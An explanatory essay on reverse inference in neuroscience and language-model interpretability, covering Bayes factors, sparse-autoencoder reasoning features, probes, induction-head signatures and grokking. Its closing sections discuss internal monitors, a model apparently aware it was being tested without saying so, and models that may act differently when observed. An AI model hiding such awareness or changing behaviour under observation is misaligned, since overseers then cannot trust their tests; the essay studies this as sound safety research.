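Neuroscientists who use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, usually give people a task that involves a particular process, such as language, and see which regions become more active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that they also often infer the process from the active region, and called this reverse inference. For example, one group found that rats' striatum, a region linked to reward, was more active when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that rats find suckling more rewarding.

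Reverse inference isn't deductively valid, because a different process might have produced the same activity. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. If C means that the process is under way and A means that the activity occurs, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

P(C) is the prior, the probability assigned, before looking at the activity, to the process being under way. Suppose the activity appears in 80 per cent of cases with the process and 40 per cent of cases without it. A prior of 50 per cent then rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67 per cent. But a prior of 10 per cent rises only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or 18 per cent. In both cases the activity doubles the odds, a multiplier called the Bayes factor.

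Poldrack estimated the Bayes factor for Broca's area, a region long associated with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 19 per cent of the comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of those that didn't. The Bayes factor was therefore about 2.3, enough to raise the probability that a task involved language from 50 per cent to 69 per cent. By convention, anything below 3 is weak evidence. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. A lack of activity would be even weaker evidence. The region was inactive in 81 per cent of the language comparisons and 92 per cent of the others, so finding it inactive would lower the probability only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent.

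In 2011 the *New York Times* published an article by Martin Lindstrom, who writes about marketing, under the headline "You Love Your iPhone. Literally." Lindstrom had scanned 16 people while they heard or watched a ringing iPhone and found activity in the insula, which he associated with love and compassion. In *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011), Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies. Yarkoni (2011), in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, suggested the simpler explanation that people pay attention to a sudden sight or sound. Poldrack recalls in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* that four years earlier the same newspaper had published an article interpreting insula activity as disgust at a presidential candidate.

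Bayes' rule limits what Lindstrom could have learned from the scans. Dividing both sides by the prior gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(C)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A)}$$

The numerator on the right-hand side can't exceed 1, so if the insula is active a third of the time, seeing it active can at most triple the probability of love, even if love always activates it. If nearly any ringing sound activates the insula, as Yarkoni expects, then P(A) in this experiment was close to 1 and the scans provided almost no evidence of love.

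### Named rivals and decoded patterns

The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed a more modest kind of reverse inference, which compares how well the activity fits two named processes:

$$\frac{P(A \mid C_1)}{P(A \mid C_2)}$$

Suppose psychologists disagree about whether people solve a puzzle by picturing it or by talking themselves through it. If a brain region is active in 80 per cent of cases when people picture things and 10 per cent when they talk to themselves, activity there favours picturing by a factor of eight. This holds however many other processes activate the region, and nobody has to agree on a prior. However, the comparison shows only that picturing is the better of the two explanations. Both would be wrong if people solve the puzzle in a third way that also activates the region.

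A dispute about pain shows how much an inference from brain activity to a cognitive process depends on which alternatives are considered. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe how Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used an automated database of imaging studies to argue in 2015 that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. Yarkoni rejected the claim in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. One objection was that the argument rested largely on comparing pain with just three other groups of terms, so pain might only have been the best of a few poor explanations. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also compared pain with the other terms in the database, but they used a score that measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the probability of the process given the activity.

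Other researchers look for patterns of activity spread over many regions. In a method called decoding, they train a classifier on scans from people doing known tasks and then test it on new scans. In one experiment, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong trained a classifier on scans of people looking at stripes tilted one way or the other. They then showed people both sets of stripes at once, and the classifier identified which set each person was attending to with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argue that decoding solves the problem of reverse inference, because two processes that activate the same region may produce different patterns in it.

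In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf replies that a classifier will use any difference that improves its accuracy. If two tasks require different hand movements, the classifier may tell them apart by activity in the motor cortex, even if people think the same way during both. Weiskopf therefore distinguishes activity that only predicts a process from activity that carries it out. Prediction is enough to build a brain-controlled device, but not to find the mechanism of a capability.

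Both defences assume an existing list of processes. Machery's comparison requires two processes that are already named, and a classifier can output only the labels its trainers gave it. If "reasoning" covers several processes, a classifier trained to detect it will detect whatever the chosen tasks share, which may be only their difficulty. The database Poldrack used had a single entry for reasoning, alongside equally broad ones such as attention and music. Poldrack thought that powerful reverse inferences would require a more detailed list.

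### What is easier in a language model

Interpretability researchers have several advantages over neuroscientists. They can record every number a model computes, whereas an fMRI scan averages over many neurons. They can run the model on millions of texts to see how often some activity occurs, so they don't depend on which experiments other people chose to publish. They can also disable the activity, or insert it where it would not normally occur, and see what changes, which researchers can seldom do with people.

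These advantages make it much easier to measure how selective some activity is and whether it has any effect. They don't help researchers tell when a process is under way, which is necessary for estimating P(A | C). To study reasoning, researchers usually compare the model's activity on text that contains reasoning with its activity on text that doesn't. But text that contains reasoning has its own vocabulary, and a model may process the words of someone else's argument without reasoning itself. Researchers can't simply use the model's answers to tell when it is reasoning, either. Poldrack noted that inferring a process from behaviour has the same weakness as inferring it from brain activity, since several processes can produce the same answer.

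### A search for reasoning features

Several groups have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for "reasoning features" in models' activity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features represent reasoning. They used six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The reasoning texts included worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the non-reasoning texts came mostly from the web.

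They began with the usual method, which is to pick the features that differ most between the two kinds of text. For each feature they took its highest activity in each 64-token passage and calculated

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

where the terms on top are the average activity on each kind of text and s is the pooled standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The 100 highest-scoring features in each configuration became candidates, and in the main experiments their average scores ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. By Lindstrom's standard, the researchers could have stopped there and announced that they had found reasoning.

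They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must respond reliably to reasoning and much less to other text. It must not respond to other text just because it contains phrases common in reasoning. It must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, for example by putting three at the beginning or scattering them through the passage. This significantly raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates, depending on the configuration. That range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by whichever way of inserting tokens affected it most. In the 14 configurations of the main experiments, the inserted tokens had a large effect on 23 to 66 per cent of candidates.

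The researchers gave the candidates that resisted this test a harder one. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, guessed what pattern a feature responded to and wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it raised the feature's activity above half its previous maximum, and a paraphrase counted against it if the activity stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The researchers tested 248 features and found both kinds of counterexample for every one, so none met their criteria. Some features responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given".

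Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three features from one configuration of the 12-billion-parameter model. On competition mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 26.7 per cent to 20.0 and 10.0 per cent with two of the features, and stayed the same with the third. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent with the three features. Amplifying these features didn't improve the model's reasoning. But they added twice each feature's maximum activity, which may have disrupted the model in general, so the drops don't show what the features normally do.

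These results are strong evidence against calling any of the tested features the model's representation of reasoning, but weaker evidence that the features are useless as signs of reasoning. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and even a very good indicator may have some. By Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence from a feature depends on how often it is active with and without reasoning, which a deliberate search for counterexamples doesn't measure. For example, a smoke alarm that can be set off by burnt toast is still good evidence of a fire if people rarely burn toast.

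### Why sparsity may favour surface cues

SAEs may tend to find surface cues because of how they work. An SAE tries to reconstruct the model's activity accurately while paying a penalty for every feature it uses. Ma and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the activity during reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction, v₁. The second, g, varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and spreads over many other directions. Let x be the activity's true size along one of the directions. With a penalty of strength λ, the best reconstruction keeps

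$$z = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max\!\left(|x| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

It therefore shrinks everything by a fixed amount and drops whatever is smaller than that.

Suppose a and b are both 1, the fixed amount is 0.2, and the variable part spreads evenly over 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64 per cent of its energy (its squared size). The variable part has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction, which is less than the fixed amount, so the reconstruction drops it almost everywhere and keeps about 1 per cent of its energy. Both parts started out equally large, but a researcher who looked only at the SAE's features would see little besides the cue.

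This explains how a feature can separate reasoning from other text without representing any reasoning. But the result depends on assuming that the cue is the only stable part. If a model also had a stable direction for some step in reasoning, such as noticing a contradiction, an SAE could keep that direction just as easily. Ma and colleagues present the analysis as a reason to test features carefully, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

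### World models and word associations

Probes raise a similar problem. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on Llama 2 to predict the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died. They described their findings as the basic ingredients of a world model, an internal representation of what the text is about. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how well the same kind of probe would do with much simpler information.

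Barenholtz replaced the model's activity with static word vectors. Each vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. The vector for a name is the average of the vectors for its words, so nothing processes the name in context. Probes on these vectors explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variance in places' coordinates and 42 to 57 per cent of the variance in years of death. Probes on the activity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 explained about 87 and 78 per cent.

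Two places with the same name have the same averaged vector, so Barenholtz also tried vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. These explained 79 per cent of the variance in coordinates, compared with about 90 per cent for Llama on the same places. For years of death, they explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 82 for Llama. The words associated with a place can contain a lot of information about where it is. For instance, eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising".

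A high score on this test doesn't require information about where places are within their countries. A predictor given only each place's country, and which always predicted the average position of that country's places, would explain at least 96 per cent of the variance. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, every probe predicted the coordinates of places there less accurately than guessing their average position every time would have.

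Barenholtz found similar results for inner states. Researchers had reported that language models represent pain and emotions, partly because probes could identify the emotion in stories that never named it. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to identify the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for uniform guessing. A story that avoids the word "grief" can still contain other words that people use when they write about grief.

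A probe's success is weak evidence of a world model if word associations alone would also make the probe succeed, because the Bayes factor is then close to 1. Suppose a probe would succeed on 95 per cent of models that have a world model and 80 per cent of those that have only word associations. Its success would then raise the probability that a model has a world model from 50 per cent to 54 per cent.

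Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. Llama's median error for places was 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 for the Wikipedia vectors, so it had more precise information about where places are. The Wikipedia vectors also had an advantage, because Barenholtz specified for the probe which place each name referred to, while Llama had to infer it. Evidence that a model uses a representation would support the claim that it has a world model more strongly than a higher probe score would. Altering the Othello model's record of the board changed the moves it made, and no test of static word vectors can undermine that evidence.

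### Selective features with small effects

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested whether the most selective features are also the ones that matter most to the model's output, using the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Munigety used an SAE to find 15 features that were much more active when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one.

Disabling one of these features reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name by about 0.7 logits, compared with an average preference of 3.7. The features therefore had some effect in the direction their selectivity suggested. But when Munigety disabled all 15 at once, the model still chose the right name 98 per cent of the time. The 15 features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activity, so the model may have relied on information in the rest of the activity.

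The more selective features tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). Fifteen features from one small model are too few to show that this is generally true, and the true correlation could be much weaker. But the pattern is plausible, because a feature can have a very high selectivity ratio by being almost inactive for the wrong name, even if later parts of the model make little use of it.

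Munigety also changed the names and the wording of the prompts. The features still activated when they should, but disabling them had much less effect than before. A feature can therefore remain a good sign of the right answer after the model has mostly stopped depending on it, and monitoring only the feature's activity would not reveal the change.

### What would make the inference sound

A reverse inference requires a description of the process that doesn't mention the activity, and a list of other possible causes of that activity. For Yavuz's two-step question about *The Lion King*, the claim might be that a model first identifies Simba and then uses that to reach Scar, who killed Simba's father. A rival explanation is that any mention of the film activates a representation of Simba, whether or not the model uses it to answer.

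Researchers could compare how often the Simba activity appears for questions that require identifying him and for questions that don't, such as who directed the film. They could then replace that activity with activity that represents Hamlet. If the model is using the character to find the killer, it should now answer "Claudius", while its answer about the director should stay the same. Showing that the activity affects the answer isn't enough to establish what role it plays, but confirming a specific prediction like this one would provide some evidence of that role.

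Combining the two kinds of evidence can help a great deal. Suppose the activity alone has a Bayes factor of 2, as in the first example, and the replacement would work in 80 per cent of cases with the process and 10 per cent without it. A successful replacement then has a factor of 8. If the two results are independent given whether the process is present, their factors multiply to 16, which raises a prior of 10 per cent to 64 per cent, compared with 18 per cent from the activity alone. The combined evidence is weaker if a single confound, such as a shared phrase, could produce both results.

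Some uses of reverse inference don't have to meet this standard. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish a strong form, which justifies accepting a conclusion, from a weak form, which only suggests a hypothesis worth testing. The weak form suits language models well because hypotheses about them are easy to test. Ma and colleagues similarly recommend treating a feature that separates reasoning from other text as a hypothesis.

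### When a search finds nothing

The models may have been reasoning even though Ma and colleagues found no reasoning feature. The researchers acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, or represented in a way that no single direction captures. Their analysis of sparsity suggests that an SAE would preserve such a process poorly. They also looked at passages of only 64 tokens, and a process that unfolds over a long solution might leave no distinctive trace in any one passage.

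A failed search is stronger evidence against a process the more likely the search was to detect that process if it were present. Suppose a model that reasons has a 30 per cent chance of containing a single feature that this method would detect, and a model that doesn't reason has no chance. If the prior probability that the model reasons is 50 per cent, finding nothing would lower it only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.50), or 41 per cent. If the chance of detection were 95 per cent, finding nothing would lower it to about 5 per cent.

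A search of brain activity can miss information that is there. Recordings from single neurons in macaques' visual cortex contain information about which face the animal is looking at, but decoding from fMRI patterns failed to recover it. Weiskopf says this is probably because neurons with similar responses aren't close enough together for a scan to pick them out. Without the single-neuron recordings, researchers might have concluded that the region didn't distinguish between faces.

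Researchers could make a failed search informative by first trying their method on a system they know carries out the process. They can do this for simple algorithms by writing the weights of a small transformer themselves. It is harder for reasoning, because they would first have to agree on an example of a network that reasons.

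## Whether internal signatures can measure a capability without a benchmark

If researchers could reliably tell from internal activity which process a model was using, they might not need to score its answers. They could instead compute an internal signature, a number taken from the model's weights or activity that indicates whether it has a certain mechanism. The induction score is an example. If a capability is the same thing as its mechanism, as the strictest realists hold, a good enough signature would measure it more directly than any benchmark.

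Internal signatures are attractive partly because leaked test questions can't inflate them. For example, researchers compute the induction score on newly generated random tokens, so memorised answers can't raise it. A behavioural test of copying could use random tokens too, so this advantage matters most for abilities that are hard to test with new questions.

A signature might also reveal a capability early, because a model could have most of a mechanism before the mechanism is strong enough to change its answers. Developers worried about a dangerous skill would want to know about it before the model used it.

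### A network that learned before its scores improved

The best evidence that signatures can do both of these things comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly generalises to new ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in small transformers that learned to add on a clock with 113 numbers instead of 12. In the main experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

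The finished network used dials much like those that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in language models. It had five of them, and it scored each possible answer c to the sum a + b by roughly this formula:

$$s(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

Here k is how many turns a dial makes as the numbers run from 0 to 113, and α is that dial's weight in the network. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. Then a + b − c is 113, so every dial has made a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If all the weights are 1, the right answer scores 5. The neighbouring answer, 8, scores about −2, because the dials point in different directions. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's actual scores.

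Nanda and colleagues then used the five dials to define two measures that they could apply to earlier snapshots of the network:

$$L_{\text{restricted}} = \ell(z_{\text{key}}), \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = \ell(z - z_{\text{key}})$$

Here z is the network's scores, z_key is the part of those scores that comes from the five dials, and ℓ is the usual loss. Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with the dials alone. Excluded loss measures how well it would do without them, and the researchers computed it on the training sums. If excluded loss is low, the network can still answer those sums from memory.

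Both measures changed steadily before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped. The network learned the general method first, and its accuracy jumped only as the training method, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

If an evaluator had tested this network only on its training sums, the benchmark would have been completely contaminated, and the network would have scored perfectly from early on. Excluded loss still distinguished memorization from calculation. Restricted loss improved while the network was failing on new sums, which is the kind of early warning developers want.

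However, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep because they had already analysed the finished network. Someone watching a new network would not know the frequencies in advance, and might not know to look for dials. Barez and colleagues note that researchers still usually derive such measures from a finished mechanism and apply them retrospectively, and that grokking remains the most complete demonstration. The measures also don't predict when the jump will come, since that depends on how quickly the network loses its memorised answers.

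It is unclear how far the example extends. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), researchers have observed grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks, though also in networks other than transformers. The induction score is the obvious signature to watch during training for in-context learning. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, researchers could have done little to predict the rise in few-shot accuracy from this score, because accuracy began to rise as soon as induction heads appeared.

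### Raising the signature without the capability

If a signature measures a capability, changes that strengthen the signature should usually strengthen the capability too. Sabry and Belz tested this by giving models the same amount of computation but adding snippets of repeated random tokens to only some models' training text. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on four mixes: natural text alone, and natural text with snippets in which 20 random tokens were repeated in the same order, in reverse order, or in an order chosen at random each time. At the start of training, each natural text had a 50 per cent chance of being preceded by a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end.

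The table compares natural text with the mix whose snippets repeated in the same order. The simple tasks are 19 few-shot exercises, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list. The last two columns give the relative change in accuracy on these tasks after Sabry and Belz disabled either the strongest induction heads or the same number of random heads.

| Parameters | Training text | 14 standard benchmarks (%) | Simple tasks (%) | Induction heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
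|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural | 22.7 | 5.3 | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion | With snippets | 21.9 | 4.1 | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | Natural | 23.6 | 9.6 | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | With snippets | 23.9 | 7.8 | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | Natural | 24.2 | 20.0 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | With snippets | 23.9 | 15.2 | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Snippets made induction heads appear about three layers earlier in the smallest models and two layers earlier in the middle ones. But the snippets didn't make the models better at learning from examples. Scores on the standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest model did clearly better on the simple tasks when trained on natural text alone. Models trained with snippets were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism is different from making it "load-bearing",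 meaning that the model's performance depends on it.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The standard benchmarks were too hard for these models to reveal much. Every model scored between 25.9 and 27.7 per cent on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing would give 25. The largest models don't show a signature without the capability either, because the snippets failed to raise the signature at that size. Of these, the model trained on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads, did better on the simple tasks, and lost more when Sabry and Belz disabled those heads. The signature and the capability diverged only in the smaller models, which got at most about 10 per cent of the simple tasks right. In the smallest, disabling random heads raised accuracy by 17 per cent in relative terms, which was less than one percentage point, so differences of that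 size could easily be noise.

The comparison between sizes is stronger evidence against the induction score. The strongest heads scored close to 1 in the two smaller sizes and well below 0.5 in the largest. Yet the largest model trained on natural text got almost four times as many of the simple tasks right as the smallest. Ranking these models by their strongest induction head would have put the best one last. Sabry and Belz suggest that a model with more heads in each layer may spread copying across them, so that no single head scores highly.

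### Why a signature may not carry the load

Redundancy is one reason a strong signature can go with a small ablation effect. Suppose a model needs a total push of 2 units to copy the right token, and each induction head supplies 1. A model with two such heads fails if it loses either. A model with four has twice the total signature, but it can lose any two and still succeed.

Redundancy is a likely explanation for the smaller drops in the models trained with snippets. Sabry and Belz disabled the top 2 per cent of heads in each layer, which means one head in models with 12 to 24 heads per layer. Any other induction heads in the same layer kept working, so the smaller drops may reflect spare heads rather than little use of induction. Researchers could test this by disabling every head with a high induction score at once.

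A head can also score high on the probe but contribute little to the task, because the two differ. When a model reads repeated random tokens, copying is the only way to predict what comes next. On an ordinary question, the model may already get the answer from facts stored in its MLPs, in which case the induction head's output doesn't change the answer.

These results weaken the claim that a signature is safe from contamination. Training text that resembles the probe can raise an induction score, even though leaked benchmark questions can't. Sabry and Belz guarded against this by measuring the score on sequences of 500 tokens, far longer than the 20-token sequences in the snippets. Developers who advertised their models' internal signatures would have a reason to train for them, just as some now have a reason to train for benchmarks.

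### The calibration problem

Another objection applies even to a signature that tracks performance well. Researchers accept it as a measure of a capability only because it agrees with behaviour in the cases they have checked. If it then gives a high value to a model that does badly on a benchmark, the conflict seems to count against the signature and never against the benchmark. If so, a signature can save time but can't show that a behavioural test is wrong.

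The same argument would rule out trusting a thermometer over your own skin, because touch first led people to trust thermometers. But people had good reason to prefer the thermometer. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading, and what each hand touched before explains why the sensations conflict.

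Scientists also learned to check thermometers against one another. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed over the whole scale. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers continued to agree. Regnault could therefore prefer air to mercury without relying on touch or on any theory of heat.

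A standard result in statistics shows how a measure can turn out to be better than the ones that researchers used to check it. Suppose a capability C affects scores on two benchmarks, B and D, and also a signature S, and that the errors in the three measures are independent. If r is a correlation across many models, then

$$r_{SC} = \sqrt{\frac{r_{SB}\,r_{SD}}{r_{BD}}}$$

Suppose the two benchmarks correlate 0.49 with each other, and the signature correlates 0.63 with each of them. The signature's correlation with the capability is then 0.63/0.7, or 0.9, while each benchmark's, calculated by the same method, is only 0.7. The signature is the best of the three measures, even though researchers have compared it only with the two benchmarks.

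Contamination can spoil this calculation, because it gives the benchmarks a shared source of error. If the same models had memorised questions from both, the benchmarks might correlate 0.70 with each other instead of 0.49. The formula would then put the signature at about 0.75 and the benchmarks at about 0.84, which reverses their true order. To avoid this, researchers need a test whose errors have a different source, such as newly written questions.

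Before researchers could trust a signature over benchmarks, as they came to trust thermometers over touch, it would have to agree with behaviour where nobody disputes what a model can do. Different ways of computing it should give similar results. Researchers would also have to know the range of models it works for, just as physicists know that a mercury thermometer is useless below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. And when the signature conflicts with a benchmark, further tests should usually support the signature. Restricted loss met this last condition in the grokking network, which later solved the sums it had been failing. The induction score doesn't yet meet the condition about range, because its values can't be compared between models of different sizes.

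The thermometer reply is limited because even after people stopped treating touch as the final test of temperature, they still checked thermometers against other physical changes, such as melting and boiling. Likewise, a signature could give researchers good reason to distrust a particular benchmark only if it predicted other behaviour better than the benchmark did.

### Belief and mere acceptance

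Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should observe a model's behaviour in many different contexts before they try to interpret its internals. Their main example is belief. On one proposal, an internal state of a model counts as a belief if it is usually true, fits with the model's other beliefs, occurs across many subjects and guides the model's output. Researchers look for such states by training probes on true and false statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican".

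Friedman and Duede object that a state can meet these conditions without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent when defending them in court, but not when deciding whether to lend them money. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what people accept depends on what is at stake. To tell which state someone is in, we can change the stakes but not the evidence and see whether they still act as if the claim were true. A probe trained on a list of facts can't distinguish the two, because the stakes never vary in its training data.

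They find a parallel in neuroscience, where observing an animal's behaviour showed researchers what to look for inside it. Weakly electric fish locate objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and they adjust it when another fish comes near so that the two fields don't interfere. Researchers mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produce signals that cover only a small area until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied similar signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

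Friedman and Duede recommend giving language models severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the attribute being tested. They accept that work on mechanisms is worth pursuing, but don't think it matters most.

A realist can agree that contexts have to vary and still measure what happens inside the model. Suppose a model says a mushroom is edible when asked in a quiz, but says it isn't when someone is about to eat it. The answers alone don't show whether the model has stopped treating the mushroom as edible or has only become more cautious about saying so. Researchers could record the model's activity in both cases. If its representation of the mushroom stays the same and only later activity differs, caution is the better explanation. If the representation itself changes with the stakes, it looks more like acceptance. So the example counts against probes calibrated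 in only one context, not against internal measures in general.

Researchers can read every number in a language model, but they can't do the mushroom experiment until they know which numbers represent "edible", and they would normally learn that by seeing how the model uses them. So Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein overstate the advantage of internal access when they make the stronger realist claim, quoted by Friedman and Duede, that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people but "perfect internal access" to them.

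Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests have a weakness too, since a model may act differently if it detects that someone is observing it. The test is then no longer severe, because a model could pass it without having the attribute the test was meant to reveal.

### Internal monitors in practice

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two copies of a language model. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activity accurately, but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, some of the tool's descriptions of its activity indicated that it believed it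 was being tested when it hadn't said so.

The researchers therefore checked their findings by other means, including changing the prompt. They also tried the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, so they knew what a correct investigation should find. AI agents with the tool did better at this investigation than agents without it. Planted faults can be used to calibrate such a tool, although they may be easier to read than faults that arise on their own.

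Anthropic now uses tools of this kind, which translate internal activity into text, as the basis for monitoring models in use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this translation has gone better than trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult. The company's interpretability team has moved away from that goal and now concentrates on safety research that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

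Lindsey considers this work urgent because a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other team members, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and judging progress by experiment.

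The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques, including internal ones, as new and their limits as poorly understood. Anthropic's monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour as it happens, not to score capability. A monitor that misses some cases can still be useful alongside other safeguards, but a signature that replaced a benchmark would have to give comparable values for every model that evaluators wanted to rank.
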